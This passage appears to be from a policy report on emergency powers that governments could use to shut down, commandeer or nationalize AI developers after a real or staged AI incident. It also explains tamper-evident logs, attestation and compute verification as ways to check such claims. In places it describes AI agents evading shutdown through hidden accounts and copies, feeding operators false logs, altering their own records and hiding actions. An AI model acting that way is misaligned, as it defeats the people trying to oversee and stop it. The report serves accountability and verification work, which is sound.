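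These regulations can authorize the government to requisition, confiscate or destroy property, with or without compensation, so they could in principle allow it to take ownership of a data center or a copy of a model. But the government must believe that the measures are urgent, that existing laws may not be enough, and that each measure is proportionate. The regulations lapse after seven days unless both houses of Parliament approve them, and after 30 days in any case, although the government can make new ones. During the Covid-19 pandemic, ministers asked Parliament for a separate law instead of using these powers.

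A British minister with a false story about AI would therefore have to persuade Parliament within a week. A government with a large majority might do this easily, but it would have to defend the claim in public while the evidence was still fresh.

In February 2025, China issued a revised national emergency plan that includes AI among the security risks officials should prepare for. The plan sorts emergencies into four levels of severity and puts the central government in charge of the most serious. It assigns responsibilities, but the government's power over companies comes from other laws. The Emergency Response Law, for example, lets authorities requisition private property, but they must return it after use and pay compensation.

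Chinese officials would face fewer obstacles than American or British ones. The courts and the legislature answer to the Communist Party, so a developer that disputed an official account of an incident would have no independent body to turn to. The authorities would also have less need for a pretext, because they can already direct AI companies through licensing and informal pressure.

### Which powers reach shutdown, commandeering or ownership

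| Power | Shutdown | Commandeering | Ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEEPA | Partial, through bans on foreign dealings | No | Only of a foreign attacker's property |
| Defense Production Act | Arguable and untested | Yes for contracts and probably for compute, doubtful for retraining a model | Not by force |
| Section 706, wires | Yes for network connections, in a war or threat of war | Yes for communication facilities | No |
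| California emergency law | Arguable | Yes, if the state needs the property for its response | No |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | Yes | Not expressly | No |
| UK Civil Contingencies Act | Yes | Yes | Yes, by confiscation |
| China's Emergency Response Law | Yes | Yes | No, the state must return the property |

The Kill Switch Act would leave the weights with the developer, so it stops short of commandeering. But the secretary might be able to order other measures, because the bill states that the required action "may include" a shutdown or loss of user access and does not rule out anything else. A secretary might argue that handing the weights to a federal laboratory was a proportionate response to a model its developer could not control. The developer could object with good reason that all the measures named in the bill restrict a system without transferring it.

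The government would almost certainly need a new act of Congress to nationalize an unwilling American developer, and the Constitution would require it to pay fair compensation. Frontier developers are worth hundreds of billions of dollars, so Congress would also have to appropriate the money.

The government can become a part-owner more cheaply if the company agrees. In 2025 the Defense Department used the DPA's financing powers to buy a large stake in MP Materials, which mines rare-earth metals. H.R. 7688 would limit such investments. A developer facing a shutdown order might agree to sell the government a stake in return for permission to reopen, and officials could then describe the sale as voluntary.

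## From a temporary emergency to lasting control of AI

When a government orders a model shut down, the developer keeps the weights and can usually restart the model when the order ends, so the order is not a takeover. A faction that wanted to control AI for years would need the weights, enough compute, people or AI systems able to run the models, and the acceptance of courts, staff and allies. A seizure could fail if any one of these were missing.

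### What lasting control requires

The weights are the easiest part to take because they are computer files, but they lose their value quickly. Open-weight models were only months behind closed ones in mid-2026, so a group that seized one company's weights and trained nothing new could soon lose its lead. To gain a monopoly, it would also have to take over the other leading developers, and it could not reach those in China.

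Training a successor model takes huge data centers, and AI companies rent much of that capacity from cloud providers such as Amazon and Microsoft. The Cairo Review suggests that these providers may become "quasi-regulators" of AI. Whoever seized a developer would need the providers' help or have to seize them too. The most advanced chips come mainly from Taiwan, where manufacturers use Dutch machines, so allied governments that considered the seizure illegitimate could slow the supply of chips.

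A takeover could fail if even a few key researchers resigned. Slashdot's *AI CEOs Worry the Government Will Nationalize AI* reports that 100 OpenAI employees and 856 Google employees signed a letter in early 2026 urging their employers to refuse to let the military use their models for domestic mass surveillance or for killing without human oversight. Signing a letter is much easier than quitting, however. The Cairo Review describes the same risk of losing staff in China, where a nationalized lab that lost its best people could fall behind despite privileged access to state compute.

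Soldiers and officials can also refuse to comply. In December 2024, South Korea's president declared martial law, and parliament voted to end it within about three hours. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* notes that several commanders refused orders, which probably prevented something worse, though AI systems could eventually replace such people.

### Why even a shutdown is difficult

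*Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026), an October report from Brown University, examines whether US authorities could stop an escaped AI by cutting its electricity. It concludes that neither federal nor state officials could legally do so quickly. It describes cutting the power as the last of six steps.

| Step | Who would take it | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
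| 1. Detect the problem | The developer, or the company using the model | The AI hides its activity, or nobody is watching closely. |
| 2. Disconnect the AI and cancel its passwords | The developer or cloud provider | The AI has accounts that nobody knows about. |
| 3. Shut down the model | The developer | Copies are running on other people's machines. |
| 4. Shut down the data center | Its operator | The operator refuses, and a court order takes time. |
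| 5. Force network companies to cut the connection | Internet carriers and exchanges | They miss one connection, or the legal powers prove unsuitable. |
| 6. Cut the power from the grid | The utility, grid operator or government | Backup power keeps the site running, or the AI uses compute abroad. |

The researchers had a moderately dangerous system in mind. In their example, a mid-sized firm adapts a licensed model for hacking and runs it in a rented data center. Over several weeks, the agent breaks into a few hundred organizations, including hospitals, while feeding the firm false logs. The model's developer cannot switch the agent off because the license gives the developer no control over the firm's version. If the companies involved did not act voluntarily, the government would realistically have to go through the courts. Cutting the power would be an unreliable fallback, since on-site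 backup kept data centers running when they lost their grid connection in two recent events.

The finding is about what officials could lawfully do. Colgan and colleagues acknowledge that officials might disregard the legal obstacles in an extreme emergency. The finding also has little bearing on an incident like the Hugging Face attack, in which the developer could shut down its own models.

This legal gap is a good reason to prepare better shutdown procedures, but it could also make a false story more convincing. An official could claim that the government must occupy the data center because nobody can switch the system off from outside. Once inside, officials could copy the weights and take the logs, which they couldn't do by cutting the power. Officials who proposed going in before trying the earlier steps would need to explain why.

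### How a temporary measure could last

The simplest way to prolong an emergency is to renew it. Jimmy Carter declared a national emergency over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have renewed it every year for more than 45 years. A renewal attracts less attention than the original order, and officials can defend it by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong since.

Control can also last because ending it seems risky. During the financial crisis of September 2008, the US government took control of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac and replaced their chief executives. Officials described the arrangement as temporary, but it was still in place seventeen years later. The crisis was real, and keeping the companies required neither a secret plan nor a new decision. Releasing them might have disrupted the mortgage market. A government running an AI developer might likewise hesitate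 to give back a model it had called dangerous.

After an incident, a government might place officials inside a developer to watch for another escape. This need not be a takeover, since federal inspectors already work full-time at every US nuclear power plant. But officials who can veto a training run or decide who may use the best model help manage the company.

The government can also keep the most capable models to itself. According to the Cairo Review, the June 2026 executive order set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to give the government access to a model for 30 days before release, with classified testing. Early access is useful for finding dangerous flaws, but after an alarming incident officials could extend it indefinitely for any model they considered too risky to release. The public would then have to rely on officials to learn what the model could do.

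Secrecy would make such an arrangement harder to challenge. Forethought points out that government contracts often forbid AI companies from keeping data about how officials use their models, and that legislatures often lack access to this data too. A developer that depended on classified contracts would also have a financial reason not to complain.

### Soft nationalization or outright takeover

Some analysts expect government control to grow through many small measures while the companies stay privately owned, which they call soft nationalization. These measures include reporting rules, security clearances, limits on who may use a model, and government shareholdings. The Cairo Review argues that this is already happening in the United States. It predicts that AI companies will end up like defense contractors, which are privately owned but depend on the government and give it priority in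 a crisis. Because each measure has its own justification, opponents may never have a single major decision to contest.

Others think a government could take the companies over outright. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in 2024 that the United States would start some form of government AI project by 2027 or 2028. Slashdot quotes the head of Palantir, a software company that works for the military, warning that AI companies would be nationalized if they destroyed white-collar jobs and also refused to help the armed forces. A takeover has some advantages for a government in a hurry, because smaller measures work slowly, companies can challenge them in court, and executives can still refuse to cooperate when the government most needs them.

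Events so far support the first view. The United States has restricted AI companies, threatened them and bargained with them, but has not taken over a frontier developer. However, there has not yet been an AI disaster. The Cairo Review lists four things that could lead Washington to go further: a model with clearly dangerous abilities, a major training run that officials learn about too late, military dependence on AI, and a geopolitical shock such as a Chinese breakthrough. A staged or exaggerated incident could imitate either of the first two, but could hardly create years of military dependence.

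### The Pentagon's designation of Anthropic

The harshest pressure on an AI developer in 2026 came without any claim that an AI had gone rogue. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" of its model Claude. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" at the February 24 meeting and said nothing about the model being unsafe. He gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on February 27 to agree. At 3:47 p.m. that day, Trump announced that every federal agency must stop using the company's technology. Hegseth then declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label for suppliers that might, for example, spy on or sabotage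 government systems. He also barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

The Pentagon relied on two different laws, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company on nearly all its claims, finding that officials had unlawfully retaliated against it for criticizing the government. Their entire rationale was a four-page memo, written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. The memo relied on the claim that Anthropic had backdoor access to Claude once the military had installed it, but the government later backed away from that claim and conceded that Claude was no riskier than comparable models. Officials had also kept negotiating a contract right after the designation, writing that "we are very close here", which Lin thought was inconsistent with a genuine fear of sabotage.

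On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation under the other law by two votes to one. According to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026), the majority accepted that Claude's restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make it unreliable in military operations. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), by CCIA, an industry group that backed Anthropic in court, explains that the majority looked at "*what* Anthropic does, not *why* Anthropic does it", and did not require hostile intent. Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was aimed at deceptive sabotage and did not cover a contractor that openly enforced its terms.

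On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) wrote on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because since 2018 it had reversed three major rulings that had favored the executive. The government's appeal in the California case was still open in October, according to *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War*, an entry in Clearinghouse's lawsuit database. Neither appeals court was known to have ruled again by early December.

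In the meantime, the California ruling blocks the wider ban on contractors' dealings with Anthropic, while the Washington ruling lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own supply chain. The government lost under one law but kept part of what it wanted under another, much as one would expect from the soft nationalization argument. Miller (2026) reported in *US DoD reaffirmed Anthropic's supply chain risk designation, appeals court told* that the Pentagon had reaffirmed the designation in June, while the lawsuits were under way, and that Anthropic complained of learning about this late.

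But the pressure did not give the Pentagon control of Claude. Anthropic kept its weights, its staff and its two restrictions. The Pentagon could turn to other suppliers, which Hegseth said had never raised such concerns, so it may have needed Anthropic's agreement less than its threats implied.

### Would a government need a staged incident?

A government with this much leverage might seem to have no need to stage an attack. It can withhold contracts, threaten to invoke emergency laws and restrict models, as it did in June. Staging an attack would be a serious crime and would risk exposure, and the government's policy could succeed without it.

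The events of 2026 only partly support the usual reply, that a crisis brings speed, public consent and cooperation that ordinary pressure does not. The June directive took effect at once, so officials evidently do not need a crisis to restrict a model quickly. Public consent is uncertain, since most Americans want the government to keep AI under control but distrust the people who would do it.

The reply is stronger for the courts. In April, the Washington appeals court refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes the judges as weighing the "relatively contained" financial risk to one company against interfering with the military's choice of AI "during an active military conflict". But in the California case, Lin found that the government had shown no urgency to justify acting before hearing Anthropic's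 side. A report, true or false, that a model had escaped and was attacking hospitals would have supplied that urgency.

A crisis might also win over a developer's employees. Engineers who would never help officials punish their own company might willingly help them catch a dangerous model. But these engineers would also be the most likely to notice that the story was false, so their cooperation might not last.

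The objection is therefore strongest when the purpose of staging an incident is to obtain contracts, restrictions or early access, which a government can often get by ordinary pressure. It is weaker when the purpose is to take a developer's weights and keep its staff working, because pressure on Anthropic achieved neither.

### The case for public control

Public control of AI can be legitimate, and some people inside the industry have considered it. Around the start of March 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, answered questions on X about whether the government might nationalize AI companies. According to Slashdot, he said that "it might be better if building AGI were a government project". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work. Altman added that a government project did not seem "super likely on the current trajectory"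 and called for a close partnership between governments and AI companies. OpenAI would lose some independence in such a project, but it might become a leading contractor.

The democratic argument for government control is that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company. A government could also stop companies from racing one another to release unsafe models, and it has long guarded military secrets. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, made a narrower argument on behalf of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supported the Pentagon. He wrote that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but that a military that depends on an AI model faces uncertainty if the supplier keeps control over lawful uses. He also agreed with Lin that officials cannot end judicial review just by invoking national security.

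The uncertainty Thayer describes is a good reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but a weaker reason to bar other companies from dealing with Anthropic. Lin said the Pentagon was free to switch, and Anthropic had repeatedly offered to help it do so. *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment* (2026), a post on LessWrong, reported in July that a defense bill before Congress would forbid the government from designating a domestic company as a supply-chain risk for declining contract terms.

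Forethought thinks the government would probably design any national AI project during a crisis, when officials tend to use whatever plan already exists. So it wants someone to write a plan in advance, with outside audits, an expiration date and a governing board that no single group controls.

Atomic energy offers a precedent for lasting public control. After the Second World War, Congress spent months debating whether the military or civilians should control it, and scientists who had worked on the bomb campaigned for civilian control. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 created a civilian commission and gave the government a near-monopoly on nuclear materials and reactors. These controls were stricter than most current proposals for AI, but Congress had approved them openly and could change them, as it did in 1954 when it let private companies own reactors.

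## What tamper-evident logs and hardware attestation can show

A government that took over an AI developer could rewrite the records of its models' behavior to support the reason for the takeover. Two existing techniques would make that harder. A tamper-evident log is a record that lets outsiders detect later changes to it. Hardware attestation is a signed statement from a chip about what software it is running. Neither technique verifies that an entry is true when someone writes it, so a false entry gets the same protection as a true one.

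### Hashes and hash chains

Both techniques rely on cryptographic hashes. A hash function turns data of any length into a short number of fixed length, called a hash. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes whether the input is one word or a whole library. The same input always gives the same hash, but changing a single letter gives a completely different one. With a good hash function, nobody can feasibly find two inputs that share a hash. A developer can therefore publish a file's hash today and release the file next year, and anyone can check that it is the same file.

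*RFC 9683* (Fedorkow, Voit and Fitzgerald-McKay, 2024), a guide to attestation from the Internet Engineering Task Force, warns that SHA-1, an older hash function, is vulnerable to attacks that construct two inputs with the same hash. It recommends chips that use SHA-256, which had resisted such attacks when the guide was written.

A hash chain uses hashes to link the entries in a log. Each new link is the hash of the previous link joined to the new entry:

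Cᵢ = H(Cᵢ₋₁ ‖ Xᵢ)

Here H is the hash function, Xᵢ is the new entry, Cᵢ₋₁ is the previous link and ‖ joins two pieces of data end to end. Suppose a log has three entries: an agent starts a test, the agent requests an outside website, and the network gateway blocks the request. If someone later changes "blocks" to "allows", the third link changes, and if they change the second entry, both the second and third links change. Anyone who wrote down the original third link can detect either change.

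Whoever controls a hash-chained log can alter an entry and recalculate every link after it, so the change can be detected only if someone else kept a copy of the latest link from before the change.

Hash chains are also slow to check. To prove that an entry belongs to the chain, the log's operator has to supply a hash for every later entry. In a log of 1,048,576 entries, that averages about 524,000 hashes, or 17 megabytes, per proof. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) compared hash chains with their own tree-based design on a log of 80 million events. A hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event was in the log, while the tree needed about 3 kilobytes.

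### Merkle trees

Their design builds on the Merkle tree. The operator hashes each entry, then hashes the results in pairs, repeating this until only one hash, the root, is left. The root depends on every entry in the log.

Certificate Transparency, a system for exposing wrongly issued website certificates, uses the same structure. *RFC 9162* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which sets out version 2.0 of the system, gives an example with seven entries, whose hashes we can call A to G. The operator combines A with B to get AB, C with D to get CD, and E with F to get EF. The operator then combines AB with CD to get ABCD, and EF with the leftover G to get EFG. Finally, combining ABCD with EFG gives the root.

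An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To prove that the fourth entry is there, the operator supplies that entry and only three hashes: C, AB and EFG. The person checking calculates the rest.

| Step | What the checker hashes | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The fourth entry | D |
| 2 | C, which the operator supplied, with D | CD |
| 3 | AB, which the operator supplied, with CD | ABCD |
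| 4 | ABCD with EFG, which the operator supplied | The root |

If the result matches the root the checker already has, the entry is in the log. The standard adds different markers to entries and pairs before hashing them, so that nobody can pass off one as the other.

The proof stays small because each step up the tree halves the number of hashes. A log of 1,048,576 (2²⁰) entries has 20 levels of pairs, so proving that one entry belongs to it takes 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. Doubling the log adds one hash.

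A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added to the log since an earlier date. When the example log had four entries, its root was ABCD. An auditor who kept that root can check the seven-entry log by combining the old root with one more hash, EFG, and comparing the result with the new root. If the operator had changed any of the first four entries, the result would not match. For a log of 1,048,576 entries, a consistency proof contains at most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes.

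### Signed roots and outside witnesses

In Certificate Transparency, the operator regularly signs a statement containing the time, the number of entries and the root. Signing requires a private key that only the operator should have, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. People who submit an entry get a signed receipt in which the operator commits to adding the entry within a fixed time. An employee at an AI company who had reported a dangerous agent could use such a receipt to prove that the company later left the report out of the log.

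An operator can sign two different logs. It might show the government a log in which an agent escaped, and show journalists one in which the gateway stopped it. Each would pass every inclusion and consistency check. Laurie and colleagues acknowledge that a dishonest operator could get around their auditing methods this way, and leave the solution to other work.

Outside witnesses can catch this by keeping copies of the roots and comparing them. Two conflicting roots for the same number of entries, both with valid signatures, would prove that somebody with the private key had cheated. Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors pass roots to one another, or that the operator publish them publicly, for example in a newspaper. Their design assumes at least one honest auditor, because an operator who knows that nobody will ever check a root can change the entries behind it.

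Witnesses would need very little storage. If a developer published a root every minute, a day's roots would take up 46,080 bytes, plus timestamps and signatures. The harder problem is finding witnesses that no single government or company can control. A developer could send its roots to a university, a competitor and a foreign regulator, none of which would need to see the log.

An operator can still mislead people by showing them only the entries that suit it, as the NSA did with its Gulf of Tonkin chronology. In Crosby and Wallach's partial remedy, whoever writes an entry can attach a label, such as "outside connection", and the log's hash tree carries a summary of the labels up to the root. The operator can then prove that it has handed over every entry with a given label. This fails if someone left the label off or never logged the event.

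### How hardware attestation works

A log might be intact but come from a machine running the wrong software. Hardware attestation is meant to detect that. Fedorkow and colleagues describe it for network equipment that contains a Trusted Platform Module, a security chip that many ordinary computers also have. AI chips use different hardware, but the main steps are similar.

1. As the machine starts, each program measures the next one before running it. The measurement is a hash of the program.
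2. The machine adds each measurement to a register, a small storage slot inside the security chip. Software cannot write to the register directly. It can only extend it, which means replacing the old value with the hash of that value joined to the new measurement:

   new value = H(old value ‖ measurement)

3. A verifier, such as an outside investigator's computer, sends the machine a random number that nobody has used before.
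4. The security chip signs the register's value together with the random number. The private key never leaves the chip, and a certificate from the manufacturer confirms that the key belongs to a genuine device.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the random number. It then recalculates the register from the machine's list of measurements and compares each measurement with the approved version of the program.

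The register is a hash chain, so its final value depends on every measurement and on their order. If someone adds an unapproved program to the start-up sequence, the machine cannot later produce an approved value without restarting. The random number stops a compromised machine from reusing an old, clean answer.

However, a machine may freshly sign measurements that it recorded long before, as Birkholz, Thaler and colleagues point out in *RFC 9334*, a general framework for attestation. If a computer started correctly at 9 a.m. and an agent took over one of its programs at noon, its start-up measurements would still be correct at 1 p.m. Fedorkow and colleagues leave continuous checking of running programs out of their guide because it is a much larger problem.

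The first program in the sequence is another weak point, because no earlier program can measure it. If it falsifies measurements, the verifier cannot trust any that follow. The verifier also needs to know which software the machine should be running. Attestation can confirm that a machine started a particular version of a program, but people have to decide whether that version is safe.

### What current AI chips support

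NVIDIA, whose chips run many of the largest AI models, offers attestation as part of "confidential computing", which isolates a customer's data and software from whoever owns the machine. In May 2026, the software company Red Hat (2026) listed NVIDIA's Hopper and Blackwell chips as supported, with the newer Rubin generation to follow. NVIDIA's product page *Confidential AI Solutions* includes all three generations.

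The chip can do this only with a main processor from Intel or AMD that has suitable protections, as Nertney and Mandakolathur (2025) explain in *NVIDIA Secure AI with Blackwell and Hopper GPUs*. They describe protected systems of up to eight AI chips. Traffic between the chips is unencrypted on Hopper but encrypted on Blackwell.

Training a frontier model takes many thousands of chips, so eight is a serious limit. NVIDIA is extending attestation to whole racks of Rubin chips, according to a talk listing from CC Summit (2026), a confidential computing conference. The listing calls it a challenge to check dozens of processors and network switches as one trusted system. Some developers, including Anthropic, also use AI chips from Google and Amazon, so investigators might have to deal with several attestation systems.

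The slowdown from confidential computing seems modest. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* reports tests on a Blackwell system running a large open-weight model. Turning on confidential computing reduced output by 1.0 to 7.5 percent, depending on the workload. These are the manufacturer's own figures, and they don't cover training.

NVIDIA puts a private signing key into each chip during manufacture. Its online service compares the chip's signed report and the main processor's measurements with approved values. NVIDIA says this check typically happens once, at start-up, so it would miss later changes, as in the 9 a.m. example. The report also does not automatically identify the AI model, so a developer that wanted to prove which model had run would need the start-up software to measure the weights as well.

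Confidential computing products protect customers from the owners of the machines they rent. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) explains that they aim to let people send sensitive work to a public cloud while keeping it private and unaltered. An investigator usually wants to see what a developer's model did, and the privacy features can get in the way. In full confidential mode, for example, NVIDIA disables the counters that measure a chip's activity because they could reveal what the customer is doing. An inspector might have wanted those counters to tell whether the chip was training a model or only running one.

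### Verifying training and inference

Researchers are also developing compute verification, which means checking the AI calculations themselves. Most methods involve saving evidence during the original calculation and repeating part of that calculation later.

In 2021, Hengrui Jia and colleagues proposed "proof of learning", a way to check a developer's record of how it trained a model. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals, along with the data and settings it used between them. A verifier repeats the training for some of the intervals and checks that the results nearly match. They rarely match exactly because different chips round numbers differently. Later researchers found that a cheat could exploit this tolerance for small differences to forge a record with less work than real training. In 2023, Dami Choi, Yonadav Shavit and David Duvenaud described further tests that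 caught the forgeries known at the time. One test relies on the fact that models tend to do slightly better on data they have just seen.

Tamper-evident records could help expose a provoked incident. If a developer had secretly trained a model to attack other computers, a verified training history might reveal the extra training. The history would have to lead to the same weights that ran during the attack, which the developer could confirm by logging the weights' hash.

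In 2023, Shavit proposed a way to detect secret training runs. Chips would occasionally save a record of the weights in their memory, and inspectors would examine a random sample of chips. If a developer used 1,000 of its 10,000 chips for a secret run and inspectors checked 50 at random, the chance of missing the run would be about 0.9⁵⁰, or 0.5 percent. But a test with a few AI agents might use only ten chips, and the same inspection would miss it about 95 percent of the time. Random checks are therefore much better suited to finding a secret training project than to establishing what happened in a short incident.

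An investigator could check a transcript by giving the same model the same input and comparing the output with the transcript. This used to be unreliable because small differences in the order of calculations could change the output. In September 2025, the company Thinking Machines Lab sent one prompt to a model 1,000 times with deliberate randomness turned off and got 80 different answers. After its researchers changed how the software did the calculations, all 1,000 answers were identical.

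Another approach allows for small differences when a calculation is repeated. In 2025, Jack Min Ong and colleagues described TOPLOC, which saves a 258-byte fingerprint of a model's internal calculations for every 32 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces. In their tests, a verifier who repeated the calculations caught every change to the model, the prompt or the numerical precision, with no false alarms.

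A fingerprint of the original transcript could help investigators check whether someone had deleted an instruction from it. If the original prompt told an agent to attack a company and the published version did not, the two versions' fingerprints should not match. But the developer would have to save the fingerprint during the original run and put it in a log that outsiders could check. A dishonest developer could otherwise remove the instruction, run the model again and save a new fingerprint.

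A verifier who repeats a calculation needs the weights, which developers guard closely. Zero-knowledge proofs let a developer prove that it did a calculation correctly without revealing the weights. In 2024, Haochen Sun and colleagues produced such a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. Frontier models are far larger, and an agent may run for days, so proving a whole incident this way would take much more computation.

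### Applying these tools to a claimed escape

Suppose an official announces at 4 p.m. that a developer's newest model escaped its sandbox at 2:05, copied files to an outside server and is still running there. The developer logs every agent's instructions and network connections, and three outside witnesses receive the log's new root hash every minute. The developer also saves fingerprints of the model's calculations, and its machines support hardware attestation.

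| Part of the claim | What the evidence could establish | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Files left the sandbox at 2:05. | A log entry about the transfer existed by 2:06, and nobody has changed it since. | Whether the entry describes a real transfer |
| The newest model did it. | The machine started with approved software, and the model's recorded output matches its recorded input. | Whether a person or another program made the transfer |
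| No person told it to. | The logged instructions contain no such order. | Whether somebody gave an order outside the log |
| A copy is still running. | Very little, since the developer does not control the outside server | Whether the copy exists |

The first row would already be useful, because neither the official nor the developer could insert or delete a record of a 2:05 transfer after the announcement without contradicting the witnesses' roots. If the log contained no such record, the official could not claim that the developer deleted it later, and would have to argue that the developer never logged the transfer. That is possible but easier to investigate.

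A tamper-evident log cannot show that its entries were true when written. Crosby and Wallach note that a malicious user could insert "garbage", which the log would then preserve. Hardware attestation can help if the signing key is available only to an approved logging program. Outsiders could then tell which program wrote each entry and examine its code. But an approved program can still record false information that it receives from another system.

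Investigators also cannot tell from a log alone whether it is complete. Entry numbers reveal deletions, but not events that nobody recorded. Developers could reduce this risk by setting the gateway to block any connection until it has a receipt from the log. Certificate Transparency's designers similarly wanted browsers to refuse any certificate that was not in a log. But a gateway can block only traffic that passes through it. An agent with another route to the internet, like those Irregular mistakenly gave access in 2026, might leave no entry. Investigators would then need records from the outside server or the network company.

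It is better to keep the log on a separate system that agents cannot change, since some agents in the July incident had worked on altering their own records. An agent that could write to the log could not change old entries unnoticed, but it could add misleading ones.

Proving that no person directed the agent is the hardest part. Someone might have given the order in conversation, through another company's software, or weeks earlier by training the model to behave that way. A complete record of the agent's instructions would rule out the simplest explanation, that someone typed the order into the system and later denied it. To check the other possibilities, investigators would have to question people and examine the training history.

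### Who controls the keys

Anyone who gets a log's private key can sign new roots in the developer's name, and a government that took over a developer would probably get the key along with the computers. It still could not change entries covered by roots that witnesses already held. It could only add entries, and investigators could treat those added after the takeover with more suspicion.

Laurie and colleagues say that to close a log safely, the operator stops accepting entries, publishes a final signed root and can then destroy the private key. An AI developer that expected a takeover could do the same so that nobody could later extend the log under its name. The developer would have to keep the log itself, because destroying it could be a crime and would look like a cover-up.

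Attestation also depends on the chip maker's keys. Birkholz and colleagues warn that attackers can forge evidence if they compromise the device or the process that puts keys into it at the factory. A government that could order the manufacturer to certify a false key or approve altered software would not need to break into anything. There is no public evidence that the US government has made NVIDIA do this, but it has influence over the company, which needs government permission to sell advanced chips to China.

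Other governments may distrust the chips for the same reason. In July 2025, Chinese regulators summoned NVIDIA over alleged backdoors in a chip it sold in China, and the company denied that its chips had any. An attestation from an American chip might therefore do little to persuade Chinese officials to believe an American company's account of an escape.

Checking the evidence through a second company may still mean relying on NVIDIA. Intel's verification service checks Intel's own processors but forwards the evidence from NVIDIA's chips to NVIDIA's service. Someone faking a report might have to fool both companies. This gives some protection against a dishonest employee at one of them, but less against the US government, which could pressure both.

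A chip maker could also make genuine evidence look unreliable by revoking the certificate that supports it. According to NVIDIA's *GPU Claims*, the company's attestation results show whether a certificate is valid, expired, invalid or revoked. Revocation is necessary when someone steals a key, but a government could demand it to discredit a developer's records. Witnesses could guard against this by saving attestation results as they arrive, along with the certificates' status at the time.

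Researchers have demonstrated physical attacks on this kind of hardware. Nertney and Mandakolathur write that NVIDIA's protections cover basic physical attacks but not "sophisticated physical attacks". These attacks matter most after a takeover, when the government would have the machines. Attestations that outsiders collected before the takeover would deserve more trust than new ones from the same machines.

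### Privacy and trade secrets

Developers have good reasons not to publish their logs, which may contain customers' conversations, security weaknesses and details of unreleased models. With a Merkle tree, a developer could release one entry from the log of 1,048,576 entries, along with 20 hashes, and keep the rest secret. The developer should add a random value to each entry before hashing it, because outsiders could otherwise guess a short entry such as "connection blocked" and check the guess against its hash.

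Customers may also have a legal right to have their data deleted, which seems to conflict with a log that nobody can change. A developer can avoid most of the conflict by storing the conversations elsewhere and putting only their hashes in the log. If it deletes a conversation, the hash still shows that a record existed, but not what it contained. Crosby and Wallach also describe a way to delete old entries under agreed rules and prove that nothing else was removed. The rules would need an exception for incidents under investigation, or a developer could legally delete the most important evidence.

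Attestation also creates privacy risks. Birkholz and colleagues note that the evidence reveals a lot about a machine's software, which could help an attacker find a vulnerable machine. NVIDIA states in its product terms that it may collect customers' internet addresses and information that uniquely identifies their chips. A government with access to that data might learn where a developer keeps its machines, which would help officials plan a seizure.

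The same technology could let investigators examine secret records without taking them away. Before sending any transcripts, a developer could request an attestation from the investigators' computer showing which program would read them. The program might search for every instruction that mentioned the victim and report only those. Both sides would have to agree on the program in advance, and an investigator limited to one search could miss evidence that nobody had thought to look for.

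## Who could check a claimed AI incident

A tamper-evident log exposes a false claim only if someone outside the dispute can read it and the public believes that person's report. A good checker needs access to the evidence, the expertise to interpret it, independence from anyone who gains from the answer, and the speed to report before a government acts. Nobody who examined the Hugging Face attack met all four requirements.

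### Developers, victims and the firms they hire

A developer can start checking immediately because it has the transcripts and the staff who set up the test. It may even fault itself. OpenAI conceded in its August 26 report that it could have reacted sooner to prevent the attack, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Such an admission deserves more weight than a denial, but the developer still decides which faults to admit.

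Victims can publish without the developer's permission, as Hugging Face did five days before OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack. But Hugging Face is a technology company with its own security staff. Some of the smaller organizations that OpenAI's agents affected may have learned they were affected only from OpenAI, and they could do little to check what it said.

Either side can hire a forensic firm, which investigates break-ins and can start within hours. The client decides what the firm examines and usually controls the report. After a hacker stole customer data from Capital One in 2019, the bank's lawyers had the security firm Mandiant investigate, and the bank tried to withhold the report from customers who were suing it. A federal court made the bank hand it over in 2020. A contractor can also be involved in the incident itself. Irregular, the testing firm that mistakenly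 gave agents internet access in two of the 2026 incidents, could hardly investigate them impartially.

### The METR and Redwood inquiry

Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, another AI safety organization, carried out the most thorough outside check of an AI incident in 2026. On July 29, eight days after OpenAI accepted responsibility for the attack, they agreed with the company on seven questions to investigate: which models took part, what instructions the models had, what they did, how they reasoned, whether they hid their actions, whether they worked together, and whether the test itself had encouraged them to misbehave. OpenAI had asked for the last question.

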